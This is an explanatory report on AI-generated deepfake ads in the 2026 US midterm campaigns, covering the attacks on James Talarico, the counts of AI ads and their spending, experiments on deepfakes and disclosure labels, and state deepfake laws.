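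None of the bills has become law, and any that Congress doesn't pass before the new members take office on January 3, 2027 will expire and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, and the bills they introduced in 2026 are the best guide to what they may try to pass. Bills will still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto, and most will need 60 votes in the Senate, which favours proposals with Republican support. The ban on deceptive fakes of candidates has had some Republican support, since Josh Hawley joined Klobuchar in sponsoring the Senate version.

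## AI attack ads and the Texas Senate race

James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas, was one of the most deepfaked politicians of the 2026 midterms, according to *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026). Republican groups and his opponent, state attorney general Ken Paxton, circulated deepfakes of him from March until the last weeks of the campaign. No federal law prohibited this, and the Texas law on political deepfakes applies only in the 30 days before an election.

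Candidates in both Texas primaries had already tried AI tools on each other. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes an ad from Paxton's campaign in which his rival, Senator John Cornyn, danced with Jasmine Crockett, a Democratic congresswoman. Cornyn's campaign replied with a fake Paxton driving a convertible with "Mistress #1" and "Mistress #2". Crockett's Senate campaign wouldn't say directly whether AI had made a picture of her with an enormous crowd. The Texas Tribune (2026) couldn't tell from detection tools alone whether AI had made a video of another Republican candidate, Wesley Hunt, at a polling place, so its reporters also relied on blurred signs, a strangely folded flag and the figure's unnatural movements.

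### The Senate committee's "dramatic reading"

On March 11, about a week after Talarico won the Democratic nomination, the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's campaign arm for Senate races, published an 85-second online video. Dale's CNN report, *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico*, describes a lifelike fake of Talarico that talks into the camera for more than a minute, longer than in any of the committee's earlier fakes. Neither CNN nor Reuters reported what the committee spent on the video.

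The posts Talarico appears to read are real. He wrote most of them in 2021, about race, religion and transgender issues. In one from 2013 he recalled going to a Planned Parenthood event as a teenager. The committee invented the performance, in which the fake Talarico reads the posts proudly and praises them in between with remarks such as "oh, this one is so touching". There is no evidence that the real Talarico ever made these remarks.

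The label was least visible while the fake Talarico was speaking, when viewers most needed it. The words "AI GENERATED" appeared in the bottom right corner for about three seconds near the start, became smaller and fainter for the whole time he spoke, and were slightly larger and darker for the last five seconds. A narrator also called the video a "dramatic reading" at the beginning and end.

### The Citizens for Sanity song

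In June, Citizens for Sanity, a conservative nonprofit, posted six AI ads about Talarico over several days. The best known, which lasts 15 seconds, shows him in a dress like Julie Andrews's in *The Sound of Music*, singing a version of "My Favorite Things" that includes "changing the gender of all your offspring".

This ad contains much less of what Talarico really said. In the PolitiFact review *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions*, Tuquero (2026) traced the claim that he loves trans children to a 2023 podcast interview. Asked what he loved besides family and friends, Talarico mentioned the transgender children who had come to the State Capitol the day before to speak up for themselves. The line about changing the gender of everyone's children has no such source. In an interview two days before the group posted one of its ads, Talarico had said he opposed gender reassignment surgery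 for minors.

The other five ads also mixed real remarks with distortions. One showed Talarico at a border fence, rolling out a mat that welcomed everybody while armed, tattooed men cheered. He had said the border should have both a giant welcome mat and "a lock on the door". Another showed him as a dishevelled street preacher with a sign around his neck reading "God is nonbinary". Tuquero's review doesn't mention an AI label on any of the six ads, but some may have had one.

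Citizens for Sanity paid six figures for the campaign, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026). The Bulwark reported that the group had proudly leaked the figure itself. The ads got about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook. Six figures is a small sum in this race, where advertisers spent more than $112 million between September 8 and 27 alone, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026). But a strange enough ad also gets free coverage. Talarico's campaign had to choose between condemning the song, which would show it to more people, and leaving it unanswered.

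### Paxton's Book of Genesis

Paxton beat Cornyn in a runoff for the Republican nomination on May 26. His campaign later distributed a video of Talarico at a desk, apparently rewriting the opening of the Bible. In the video, he says, "In the beginning, God was nonbinary." By the end, he has swapped his pen for crayons and is drawing his own crowned face on an open Bible.

According to Dale Leal's El País report *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (2026), the ad uses remarks that Talarico did make in the past. The scene is fictional, and the idea that he offered the remarks as a new scripture is plainly fictional too. The voice and face seem real, but few viewers are likely to think that a Senate candidate let someone film him scribbling on a Bible.

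The label was a sentence at the bottom of the screen: "Certain video content in this ad was generated with artificial intelligence." It appeared 20 seconds in, so viewers who scrolled past before then didn't see it. The phrase "certain video content" is also a vague way to describe a scene that never took place.

El País didn't report what the ad cost. Paxton spent almost nothing on advertising in the three weeks after Labor Day, apart from about $800,000 that he coordinated with the party, according to the Wesleyan Media Project. Outside groups paid for 82.5% of the advertising in the race during those weeks, when Paxton relied on other people's money and free publicity.

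### The argument over "his own words"

The Senate committee defended its video by saying that Talarico had written the posts. Its communications director, Joanna Rodriguez, said Democrats were panicking at hearing "James Talarico's own words". A source familiar with the committee's thinking told CNN that it had only "visualize[d]" those words with a modern tool, within legal and ethical limits. The source had no comment on the lines in the video that Talarico never wrote.

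This defence has some merit. Campaigns have always been free to quote an opponent's past statements, and a video of a narrator reading the same posts over a photograph would have been an ordinary attack ad. Talarico couldn't reasonably complain that voters were learning what he had said publicly.

Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, told CNN that the staging can reasonably count as deceptive even if every post is real, because seeing a candidate read his posts "lands differently". In the video, the candidate seems to be saying the words of a five-year-old post now, and with evident pleasure. A viewer could reasonably conclude that he still holds the view, is proud of it and chose to film himself repeating it, none of which the posts prove.

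The committee could reply that the ad is realistic only to make people stop and watch. But a cartoon or an actor might have done that nearly as well, without the risk that anyone would mistake it for a recording. The invented asides are harder to defend, and they come closer to what many state laws call materially deceptive, because Talarico never praised his old posts on camera.

The label doesn't settle the dispute either. Farid, an expert in spotting fakes, missed it the first time he watched. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, viewed the label more favorably. She thought it reflected a shift from hiding AI to using it openly, perhaps because secrecy had backfired on earlier campaigns. She also expected campaigns to copy each other's tactics for fear of falling behind, which makes them less likely to adopt large, clear labels on their own.

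The song raises a different problem. Nobody needs a label to know that Talarico didn't sing it, but its claim about his policy might mislead voters, and the words "AI generated" would not correct that. The border ad has the same problem. Paxton and other critics had already misquoted the welcome mat remark, without AI, by leaving out the lock. Rules on deepfakes deal with false footage, but much of what was false about Talarico in these ads was misquotation presented with AI.

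### Fakes of Jon Ossoff and Maura Healey

Two ads in other states went further than the Senate committee's by attributing wholly invented statements to an opponent. In November 2025 Mike Collins, a Republican congressman running for the Senate in Georgia, released a video in which Senator Jon Ossoff seemed to say he had voted to keep the government shut down. The fake Ossoff added that he wouldn't know whether this hurt farmers, because "I've only seen a farm on Instagram." Collins told Axios, "Our team is doing it just like the White House." Ossoff's campaign called the video an act of deception, and later told a newspaper that it would not use such deepfakes.

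In Massachusetts, Brian Shortsleeve, a Republican candidate for governor, used AI to imitate Governor Maura Healey's voice in a radio ad about the state's economy. NBC News Clone's *AI-generated ads are trickling into political campaigns, sparking big worries*, a rewritten copy of an NBC News story, says the clip had no explicit AI notice. Its caption presented it as what Healey's ads would sound like "if she was honest", but radio listeners could not see the caption. Shortsleeve's spokesman said the campaign discloses AI when a depiction would not be obvious to a reasonable viewer.

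### How many AI ads there were

The best national figures on AI ads come from the Wesleyan Media Project (2026), a university research group that has long tracked political advertising. Its staff find AI ads mainly by following news reports, searching for ads that carry an AI notice, and watching ads for signs of AI, with the team checking any that a coder flags. Spending estimates for each ad come from AdImpact, a company that monitors ad markets.

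| Date of count | AI ads found | Estimated spending | From Republican or conservative sponsors | From Democratic or liberal sponsors | With a disclosure label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 28 | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 18% | 48% |
| September 4 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% | 11% | 31% |
| October 15 | 220 | $137 million | 81% | 12% | 27% |

The percentages are shares of ads, not of spending. The September row comes from the Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), and the October total comes from its *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). The other October figures come from Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026).

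The researchers describe all of these totals as undercounts. No federal rule requires advertisers to disclose AI, and nobody can tell from a finished ad that a chatbot wrote the script. Michael Franz, one of the project's directors, said the team catches obvious deepfakes, such as a Maine ad in which Barack Obama pats a Republican candidate on the back, but misses subtler uses. The AI count also covers only television, streaming and online ads, so it would have left out Shortsleeve's radio ad imitating Healey.

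The spending figures can overstate AI's role because they include the full estimated amount that sponsors paid to show an ad, even if AI made only a few seconds of the footage. The $137 million is therefore not what sponsors spent on AI software. In October, AdImpact put all campaign ad spending at more than $10 billion, and the ads that the project had found by then accounted for a little over 1% of it.

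The share of ads with a label fell from almost half to about a quarter in less than five months. Part of this decline probably comes from how the ads were found. In May the project's coders had only just started, and the list relied mostly on news reports and on searches for labels, which turn up labelled ads. As the coders worked through more advertising, they could add unlabelled ads that nobody had reported.

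Even so, advertisers were clearly not becoming more open. Between the September and October counts the list grew by 56 ads, and the percentages imply that only about nine of them had a label. In September unlabelled ads made up 69% of the list but 78% of the spending, so the average unlabelled ad had roughly 60% more money behind it than the average labelled one. In *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, Franz and Ridout (2026), who direct the project that produced the counts, blame the patchwork of state laws for the missing labels.

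### Why most of the ads were Republican

Republican sponsors paid for about seven times as many of the listed ads as Democratic sponsors. Part of the gap could come from how the project finds ads, since a notorious deepfake is more likely to make the news than an AI-made street scene in a Democrat's ad. Democrats had the tools but seldom used them to make ads, and the gap in visible ads is much wider than the gap in daily use that the consultants' survey found.

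The White House seems to have been the main influence on Republicans' use of AI. Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Tuquero that the Trump administration's regular use of AI imagery was "a really normalizing force", and Collins gave the same reason for his fake of Ossoff. Republicans also cited cost, telling Axios that AI ads were cheaper and easier to make than conventional ones. The Senate committee had made more than half a dozen AI ads by the spring.

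Some Democrats also used AI against opponents. Governor Gavin Newsom of California posted a video of Trump and senior officials crying in handcuffs, though much of what Newsom posts is clearly satire. In New York, Andrew Cuomo's campaign for mayor used AI to show criminals supporting his rival Zohran Mamdani. But Reuters found in late March 2026 that the Democrats' national campaign committees had not copied the Republican committee. In Wesleyan's September count, Democratic sponsors had 11% of the AI ads and 14% of the spending on them, so they spent slightly more per ad than Republicans did.

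By October, Democrats were campaigning on their restraint in using AI. *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* (Shuham, 2026) describes an ad in which Talarico walks through a warehouse full of television sets playing the attacks on him. He denies being a member of the Chinese Communist Party and denies supporting sex change surgery for children, then says he doesn't need AI because "the truth about Ken Paxton is bad enough." Another of his ads, about data centres, was labelled "Made by humans, not AI."

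### Where the $187 million figure comes from

After the election, a larger total of $187 million began to circulate. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), a short Nieman Lab item published on November 12, credits Loreben Tuquero, writing for Poynter. It says the sum was more than 3,000 times what campaigns spent in 2024 and that 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups.

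Nieman Lab doesn't name who counted the $187 million, but the figure very probably continues Wesleyan's series. The project had found less than $50,000 of spending on AI ads in the 2024 cycle, and $187 million is about 3,700 times that. The figure is also plausible given the October total, since it implies another $50 million in the last weeks before the election, when campaigns advertise most heavily. The $20 million, $80 million, $137 million and $187 million are therefore successive values of one running total, and adding them together would count the same ads several times.

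The 90% figure is harder to reconcile with the earlier counts. In October, 81% of 220 ads came from Republicans, which leaves about 42 that did not. Those 42 would make up 10% of the list only if it had grown to about 420 ads and every new ad was Republican, which is unlikely in less than a month. The 90% may be a share of spending instead, or it may include conservative groups that Wesleyan had put in a separate category.

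In May 2026, Wesleyan described its tracking of AI ads as a new line of analysis, so it probably searched for them less thoroughly in the 2024 cycle. The growth since then is real and very large, but the exact multiple is uncertain because the 2024 count was tiny and could easily be too low.

### What the result in Texas can show

Talarico won in a state that Republicans had dominated for decades. His win can't show that the deepfakes failed, although the headline of Javaid's report for NPR says that AI ads "didn't sway voters".

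Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Republicans lost up and down the ballot, including in races where AI played no visible part. If the national mood moved Texas six points towards the Democrats and the AI ads moved it one point back, the ads would have hurt Talarico even though he won. A one-point effect would be large for political advertising, but nobody could detect it from a single election result.

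El País reported in September that more Republicans were calling Paxton's nomination a mistake and expected to lose the seat. Talarico answered the ads in public, and outside groups spent enormous sums on the Texas race, most of it unrelated to AI. Sponsors also tend to attack the opponents they fear, so a list of candidates heavily targeted by deepfakes will include many who were likely to do well anyway.

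The same reasoning applies to the Democrats' belief that the ads would backfire. They had some encouragement from an AAPC Foundation poll, reported by Greenwood in October, in which 95% of likely voters thought it unacceptable to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said. But people can disapprove of an ad and still remember its message, and Talarico's win doesn't show that the fakes earned him votes.

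Before the election, strategists told Reuters that AI videos could be persuasive as well as quick and cheap, provided campaigns used them ethically. Some operatives warned Axios that voters might dismiss the videos as "AI slop" or decide that the people behind them were dishonest. After the losses, Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns were still learning how to use AI in ads and had much left to try. That may be true, but it also suits people who make ads for a living. Democrats had presented AI ads before the vote as evidence that Republicans didn't care about the truth, and winning gives them little reason to change their approach.

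Both sides can expect more of these ads in 2028. Javaid (2026) adds in *Postmortem of AI ads*, a radio version of the NPR report, that the data AI companies gathered during the midterms will help them aim future ads at very narrow audiences. How much that would help is uncertain. In the large chatbot experiments, tailoring an argument to the individual added little to its effect, although choosing who sees an ad is different from rewriting it for each viewer.

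## Experiments on AI ads and disclosure labels

The Texas result can't show how the deepfakes of Talarico affected his support. An experiment can at least show how a fake affects opinions of the person in it, because researchers randomly choose who sees it and compare them with people who don't. Most of these experiments involve only one or two viewings, often of an invented politician, so they are better at showing that an effect exists than at predicting what a real campaign would gain.

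### When viewers know the clip is fake

For *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) made their own deepfakes so that nobody could have seen them before. In two experiments, with 175 and 275 Americans, the deepfake showed an invented local official called John Carter seeming to admit on hidden camera that he had taken a bribe. In a third, with 223 people in Britain, it showed a vegan influencer seeming to confess to eating meat.

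In the second and most complete experiment, some people watched the deepfake and others watched a real recording of an actor reading the same script. Before the video, they read a notice that it was a deepfake, a general reminder that deepfakes exist, or nothing. A control group watched a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the confession. Everyone then rated whether Carter was guilty, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes).

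| Warning before the video | Average guilt rating, fake video | Average guilt rating, real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| General reminder that deepfakes exist | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| Notice that this video is a deepfake | 0.62 | 1.29 |

The control group averaged −0.29, close to "impossible to say". Without a warning, the fake was as convincing as the real recording. The specific notice reduced the fake's effect by a little over 60%.

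The first experiment had a similar result. People who read the notice rated Carter's guilt at 0.87, compared with −0.40 in the control group, a gap of almost one standard deviation. Of these 75 people, 52 said they thought the video was a deepfake, but 28 of those 52 still relied on what Carter said in it to judge him guilty.

The main weakness of the design is that Carter is fictional. People can judge a film character guilty without thinking the film is real, and some participants may have treated the confession as part of the story they were asked about. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule this out. The groups in the second experiment were also small, with 34 to 48 people each.

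*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with much larger samples, each of 1,250 people in Britain. Participants read about an invented hit-and-run crash, and most then watched an AI-generated woman claim on a podcast that she had recognised a local politician at the wheel. Warning viewers that the clip was a deepfake and probably false lowered their ratings of the politician's guilt. The warning accounted for about 13% of the variation in those ratings in the first experiment and 6% in the second. But warned viewers still thought the politician guiltier than people who had never seen the clip did. Also telling viewers that the witness had fraud convictions cut the clip's effect by only about half.

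Spearing and colleagues suggest that people dislike gaps in a story, so once they have heard who was driving and have no other suspect, they keep using that name. In these experiments the warning stayed on screen by itself for at least five seconds, so the results probably overstate how well the small labels that campaigns use would work.

In an older experiment using deepfakes of real politicians, Michael Hameleers of the University of Amsterdam and colleagues recruited more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands in 2021 and surveyed them three times within a week. The American deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the Capitol rioters (Petrova, 2026, *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*). The Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, giving an extreme anti-immigrant speech.

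Participants found both clips much less believable than genuine speeches, but the clips still lowered their opinions of Pelosi and Buma. Opinions fell most among the politicians' own supporters, since opponents already thought poorly of them. Fact-checks made the clips even less believable but did not repair the politicians' reputations.

The damage had mostly faded by the end of the week, which limits how much a deepfake in March can affect a vote in November. But campaigns show ads repeatedly, and Americans who saw the Pelosi clip twice thought even less of her. The fakes were also crude by current standards, with voice actors and visible glitches, and showed the politicians saying wildly uncharacteristic things. A modern fake in which a politician says something plausible might do more harm.

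False political stories may do as much damage in text as in video. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) compared homemade political deepfakes with the same false stories told in text and in synthetic audio, using 443 people. The deepfakes gave some viewers false memories of scandals that never happened, and in some cases they cut reported voting intention by up to 20%. But they weren't consistently more effective than text. A follow-up with 300 people found no measurable change in beliefs or memories after the deception was explained to them. This worked better than the fact-checks of the Pelosi and Buma clips, perhaps because the researchers themselves admitted to inventing the scandals.

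People may also be growing warier of video. The International Panel on the Information Environment combined 60 effects from 24 publications, with 33,801 participants in total. According to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*, the panel found that scepticism towards false images and video, including deepfakes, had risen over time, while in recent studies people found AI-written text more credible.

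### Disapproval without a penalty

Even an effective deepfake could hurt the candidate who uses it if voters turn against candidates who use AI to deceive. Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, tested whether voters do this in three studies with more than 7,600 Americans. In the first, they asked 1,199 people about fifteen uses of AI, some deceptive and some routine. The table gives the share who answered above the middle of a seven-point scale for five of these uses.

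| Use of AI by a campaign | Worries them | Breaks the norms of campaigning |
|---|---|---|
| Posing as ordinary people on social media | 76% | 70% |
| Deepfake attacking an opponent | 72% | 68% |
| Automated conversations | 68% | 64% |
| Writing | 63% | 55% |
| Deciding where to spend time and money | 50% | 48% |

People distinguished deceptive uses of AI from routine ones, but less than campaigns might hope. More than half thought that writing with AI broke the norms. Automated conversations, the item closest to AI canvassing, bothered people almost as much as deceptive robocalls.

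In the second study, 1,985 people read about campaigns using AI for deception, routine office work or voter outreach, or read nothing. Those who read about deception were more worried and more likely to think a norm had been broken, but they thought no less of either party. The third study tested directly whether people would penalize a party for deception, with 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents. Some read about deception by Democratic candidates and others by Republican ones. Even when people saw their own party's conduct as a violation, they rated the party as highly as the control group did. Independents didn't penalize either party.

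Their disapproval went towards AI instead. In the second study, 38% of people who had read about deception wanted to pause the development and use of powerful AI, compared with 29% of those who had read nothing. Jungherr and colleagues see a mismatch of incentives, because the deceiving party keeps any advantage while the harm falls on everyone who uses or builds AI, including campaigns that use it honestly.

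The study may have missed a penalty for two reasons. Participants read short descriptions and never saw a fake. The researchers also measured support for a whole party, which is hard to shift among most Americans with any piece of news. A little-known candidate caught making a deepfake has much less goodwill than the Democratic or Republican Party.

### The New York University experiment of 2024

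Scott Brennen's team at New York University's Center on Technology Policy tested how AI disclosure labels on political ads affect candidates. He described the experiment in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024). More than 1,000 people watched ads for two invented candidates for county commission. The ads carried Michigan's label, Florida's label or no label, and the candidates appeared as Republicans, Democrats or neither.

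Labels made people rate the candidate who ran the ad as less trustworthy and less appealing. Brennen called the effects "pretty small", partly because many viewers never noticed the label. Ratings fell among voters in the candidate's own party and among viewers of candidates with no party. Supporters of the other party already had such a low opinion of the candidate that it had little room to fall. Brennen thinks the loss matters more than it seems to, because ads rarely change votes but can help raise money and turn out supporters.

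The attack ads had the most surprising result. Viewers rated the attacker and the target about equally when the ad had no AI label. When it had one, their view of the attacker dropped and their view of the target stayed the same, so the target rated higher on trust and appeal, according to Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds*.

The Michigan and Florida labels led viewers to different conclusions. Michigan's said the video "has been manipulated by technical means" and showed speech or conduct that never happened, but didn't mention AI. Florida's said the video was made wholly or partly with generative AI, but didn't suggest that anything in it was false. People who saw the Michigan label mostly guessed that the technology was something like video editing, as did people who saw no label.

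Brennen's result probably doesn't fully apply to outside groups. The label reduced support for the attacking candidate, but a group like Citizens for Sanity isn't on the ballot. If voters don't hold its ads against the candidate it favours, a label on those ads would do less harm than a label on the candidate's own.

### Label studies from 2025 and 2026

The foundation of the AAPC, the political consultants' trade association, made two versions of an ad for an invented candidate for mayor, one without AI and one with an AI-generated voice and facial expressions. It showed each version with and without the line "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence." Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* reports that approval fell sharply when the line appeared, even on the ad made without AI.

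The same drop occurred on a conventional ad, so the label itself must have caused it. Viewers also paid closer attention once they saw the label. Labels in large type reduced trust, but many people missed those in small type, which gives campaigns a reason to choose small type. The article doesn't give a sample size or percentages, and the AAPC represents people who would have to use the labels. But the article's result is in the same direction as New York University's.

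Academic studies of news and social media posts consistently find that AI labels lower belief, and mostly find that little else changes. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, put an AI label on a news article about a proposed policy and showed it to a representative sample of 3,861 people in the UK. The label made the article seem less accurate but had limited other effects. Drawing more attention to the use of AI made the drop in perceived accuracy smaller. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, found that telling people a post was made by AI reduced their belief in it but barely affected whether they would engage with it.

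Labels do even less to weaken an argument. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as paying college athletes. They told some people that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average, and the label made no difference, according to PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing*. That is reasonable, because the quality of an argument doesn't depend on who wrote it. A video of a confession, however, matters only if the person really confessed.

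The panel that combined the 24 publications found that labels reduced credibility modestly on average, though results differed greatly between studies. It advised against relying on labels alone. Correcting a falsehood before people encounter it worked more consistently.

### What happens to the fakes without a label

*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* tested the effects of labels in two experiments with 11,044 people who judged political news posts. When only some of the AI images had labels, people thought the unlabelled ones were more authentic. Labels also lowered belief in posts whose claims were true.

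*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) found that when AI images were labeled, participants more often believed misleading claims that came with human-made pictures. An earlier experiment by Altay and Gilardi found no such spillover with headlines, so the effect may be specific to images. Readers probably take labels as a sign that someone is checking, then assume that anything unlabeled has passed.

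Only about a quarter of the AI ads that Wesleyan found had a label. If the effect holds for campaign ads, each label makes the unlabeled AI ads slightly more believable. The size of that effect in a real election is unknown, and voters who have never noticed a label can't infer anything from its absence.

General warnings can make people doubt real videos. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, researchers showed people five videos, one of them a deepfake, and told them that at least one was fake. Only 21.6% picked out the deepfake alone, and nearly half said that more than one video was fake. The general reminder in Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment also made viewers doubt the real confession. The psychologists advise against such reminders for that reason, although a notice that identifies a specific fake has its own drawback if other fakes are not identified.

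### Why candidates leave the label off

A candidate who labels an AI ad is fairly certain to lose a little support, while one who leaves the label off loses support only if someone finds out and voters care. The candidate can expect to keep more support without the label unless the chance of exposure, multiplied by the support lost if exposed, exceeds the support lost by labeling. For example, if labeling loses one point of support and exposure loses four, leaving the label off is the better strategy as long as the chance of exposure is below one in four.

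*The disclosure dilemma* (2025) tested public health messages, not political ads, on 1,500 people. Telling them at the start that AI had made the message reduced its credibility, and they retained 17% less of the information. Telling them afterwards damaged trust in the source much more. People who weren't told didn't suspect AI when the material looked professional.

Getting caught using AI without disclosing it is damaging but unlikely, so the campaigns that Gueorguieva and colleagues studied, which almost never disclosed AI, seem to have judged the risk correctly. Political consultants don't necessarily approve of leaving out the disclosure. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) cites an AAPC survey in which 68% of Republican consultants thought it ethical to run a wholly AI-made ad with a disclosure, but only 20% thought so without one. Among Democratic consultants,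 the figures were 56% and 11%.

If every campaign must disclose its use of AI, a candidate who does so is no longer at a disadvantage against a rival who hides it. The rule works only if the penalty for breaking it is large or likely enough to outweigh the harm a label does to a campaign. Otherwise, honest campaigns comply and dishonest ones gain from looking authentic.

Even a well-enforced labeling rule puts poorer campaigns at a disadvantage. A campaign that can afford actors and a film crew needs no label, while a poorer one that uses AI for a harmless street scene loses trust because of its label. Limiting labels to deceptive content would avoid this, but participants in the New York University experiment liked that option least and preferred a label on every use of AI.

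Labels may reduce trust in ads less as voters get used to them. In the AAPC test, people who knew more about technology lost less trust in the ad. If that becomes true of most voters, candidates will have less reason to hide their use of AI, but labels will also be less effective at warning voters about fakes.

FiftyPlusOne uses the AAPC test to argue that an AI ad mocking Talarico could make voters doubt even a later, more credible ad with the same claim. That is plausible, but the test didn't measure it. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you*, Sarah Kreps of Cornell thinks Paxton would have done better to just present Talarico's quotes than to risk getting caught up in a backlash against AI.

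### The test of human-made ads

Syracuse University professors and the research firm Ipsos tested ten human-made and ten AI-made ads on 3,000 American consumers, and reported in September 2026 that viewers preferred the human-made ads (Greenwood, 2026, *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds*). The AI ads were about 14% weaker in short-term effectiveness and 17% weaker in long-term brand building.

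All 20 ads were for consumer brands. The study suggests that AI can weaken an ad even without stigma against AI, since only a quarter of viewers could identify an AI ad with some confidence. The AI ads did best when they were direct and about a product, and worst when they told a more subtle story. A campaign's 30-second ad about an opponent's vote on taxes may be closer to the direct product ads. The Higher Ground Labs trials, which used political ads, found no such gap.

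Most consumers in the Ipsos study also said that learning an ad was AI-made didn't affect their trust in the brand, while 79% wanted companies to disclose it. Self-reported reactions are weaker evidence than the label experiments, which compared ratings from people who did and didn't see a label.

### When the recording is real

Nate Persily of Stanford told Axios that the liar's dividend is a bigger worry than people falling for fakes. The main evidence for the liar's dividend comes from five experiments in *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2023), where false denials worked against written reports of a scandal but largely failed against video.

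EGAP's *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability* describes two kinds of false denial. One appealed to general confusion, with lines such as "you can't know what's true these days". The other rallied supporters by claiming that opponents "would say anything to hurt me". Both worked among people of every party. They did not reduce general trust in the media, contrary to what many people fear. In a further experiment, a fact-check cancelled the politician's gain.

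A later experiment suggests that video may no longer protect so well against politicians' false denials. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed people video of one of two potentially scandalous incidents, after which the politician either apologised or falsely called the video a deepfake. People who read the false claim rated the politician higher on leadership than those who read the apology. This isn't a direct replication, because the only comparison was with an apology, which may make a politician look weak. Higher leadership ratings also don't necessarily mean more votes.

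In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments, some participants read a false notice that a genuine video was a deepfake. In the bribery experiment, average guilt ratings fell from 2.18 without the notice to 1.29 with it. In the vegan experiment, they fell from 2.00 to 1.56, a difference that could be due to chance. Both notices appeared to come from the platform hosting the video, and a politician's own denial would probably be less convincing.

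## State deepfake laws and the courts

Most states that regulate election deepfakes rely on disclosure labels, though in experiments warnings only partly undo a fake's effect. California and Texas passed their first election deepfake laws in 2019, and most of the other states with such laws acted in 2024 or later. By June 2026, 31 states had one, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count reported in the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026). Axios' *AI deepfakes test Oregon election law* (2026) put the number at 29 in August, perhaps because courts had struck down laws in California and Hawaii.

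### Labels and bans

Of the 31 states, 28 require labels. In many of them, a campaign can publish a fake confession by an opponent as long as it adds a notice that AI made or altered the video. Louisiana's June 2026 law, for example, requires a clear warning on ads that falsely depict a candidate. Anyone who leaves it out and damages the candidate's reputation or deceives voters risks a fine of up to $2,000, two years in prison or both. The law excludes candidates for federal office, so a fake of a Louisiana congressional candidate needs no warning.

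Louisiana also passed a law in May 2026 requiring campaign calls that copy a public figure's voice to disclose the AI at the start, which would undermine a deception like the fake Biden robocall. Colorado and Washington require a label in the file's metadata as well as on screen, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). This provenance data can help a journalist or a platform identify a video after someone has cropped out its visible label.

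Maryland, Minnesota and Texas ban some election deepfakes outright. Maryland's ban took effect on June 1, 2026, and labeling a deepfake doesn't make it lawful. But prosecutors must show actual or intended harm to a voter, a potential voter or a ballot petition. The law doesn't define that harm, and misleading people about a candidate isn't necessarily enough. Maryland also requires its top election administrator to correct credible reports of false information about voting procedures, results or rights. The administrator can ask a court to order the false information removed, though not from an online service that merely hosts someone else's post.

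A few states instead give people a kind of property right in their face and voice. A candidate in Montana or Virginia can sue over an AI imitation much as a company can sue over misuse of its trademark.

### What a typical statute contains

To define a deepfake, many state laws use the term "materially deceptive", and others set a similar test under another name. Minnesota's law covers material "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" it shows real speech or conduct, as quoted in the federal appeals court opinion *Kohls v. Ellison* (8th Cir. 2026). The judge asks what a reasonable person would believe, so it is no defence that the maker's own followers knew it was a joke.

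The Oregon Legislature's *SB 1571* (2024) sets a two-part test for deepfakes. The fake must lead a reasonable person to believe that it shows a real individual's appearance, speech or conduct, when what it shows never happened. It must also leave a materially different impression from the "unaltered, original version". The second part works well for a real speech with one word changed, but it is awkward for a video that AI generated from scratch, because there is no original to compare it with.

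The laws vary more in when they apply and in what the person responsible must have known or intended.

| State | Type of law | When it applies | Required state of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon | Label | All year | Intentional manipulation of the image or sound | $10,000 civil penalty |
| Minnesota | Ban | 90 days before an election or party nominating convention, and once absentee voting starts | Knew or should have known it was a deepfake, and meant to injure a candidate or influence the result | Criminal penalties, and state or local candidates lose their nomination or office |
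| Maryland | Ban | All year | Knowing or reckless, with an aim such as influencing a vote | Five years in prison and a $5,000 fine |
| Texas | Ban | 30 days before an election | Meant to deceive, and to injure a candidate or influence the result | One year in jail and a $4,000 fine |

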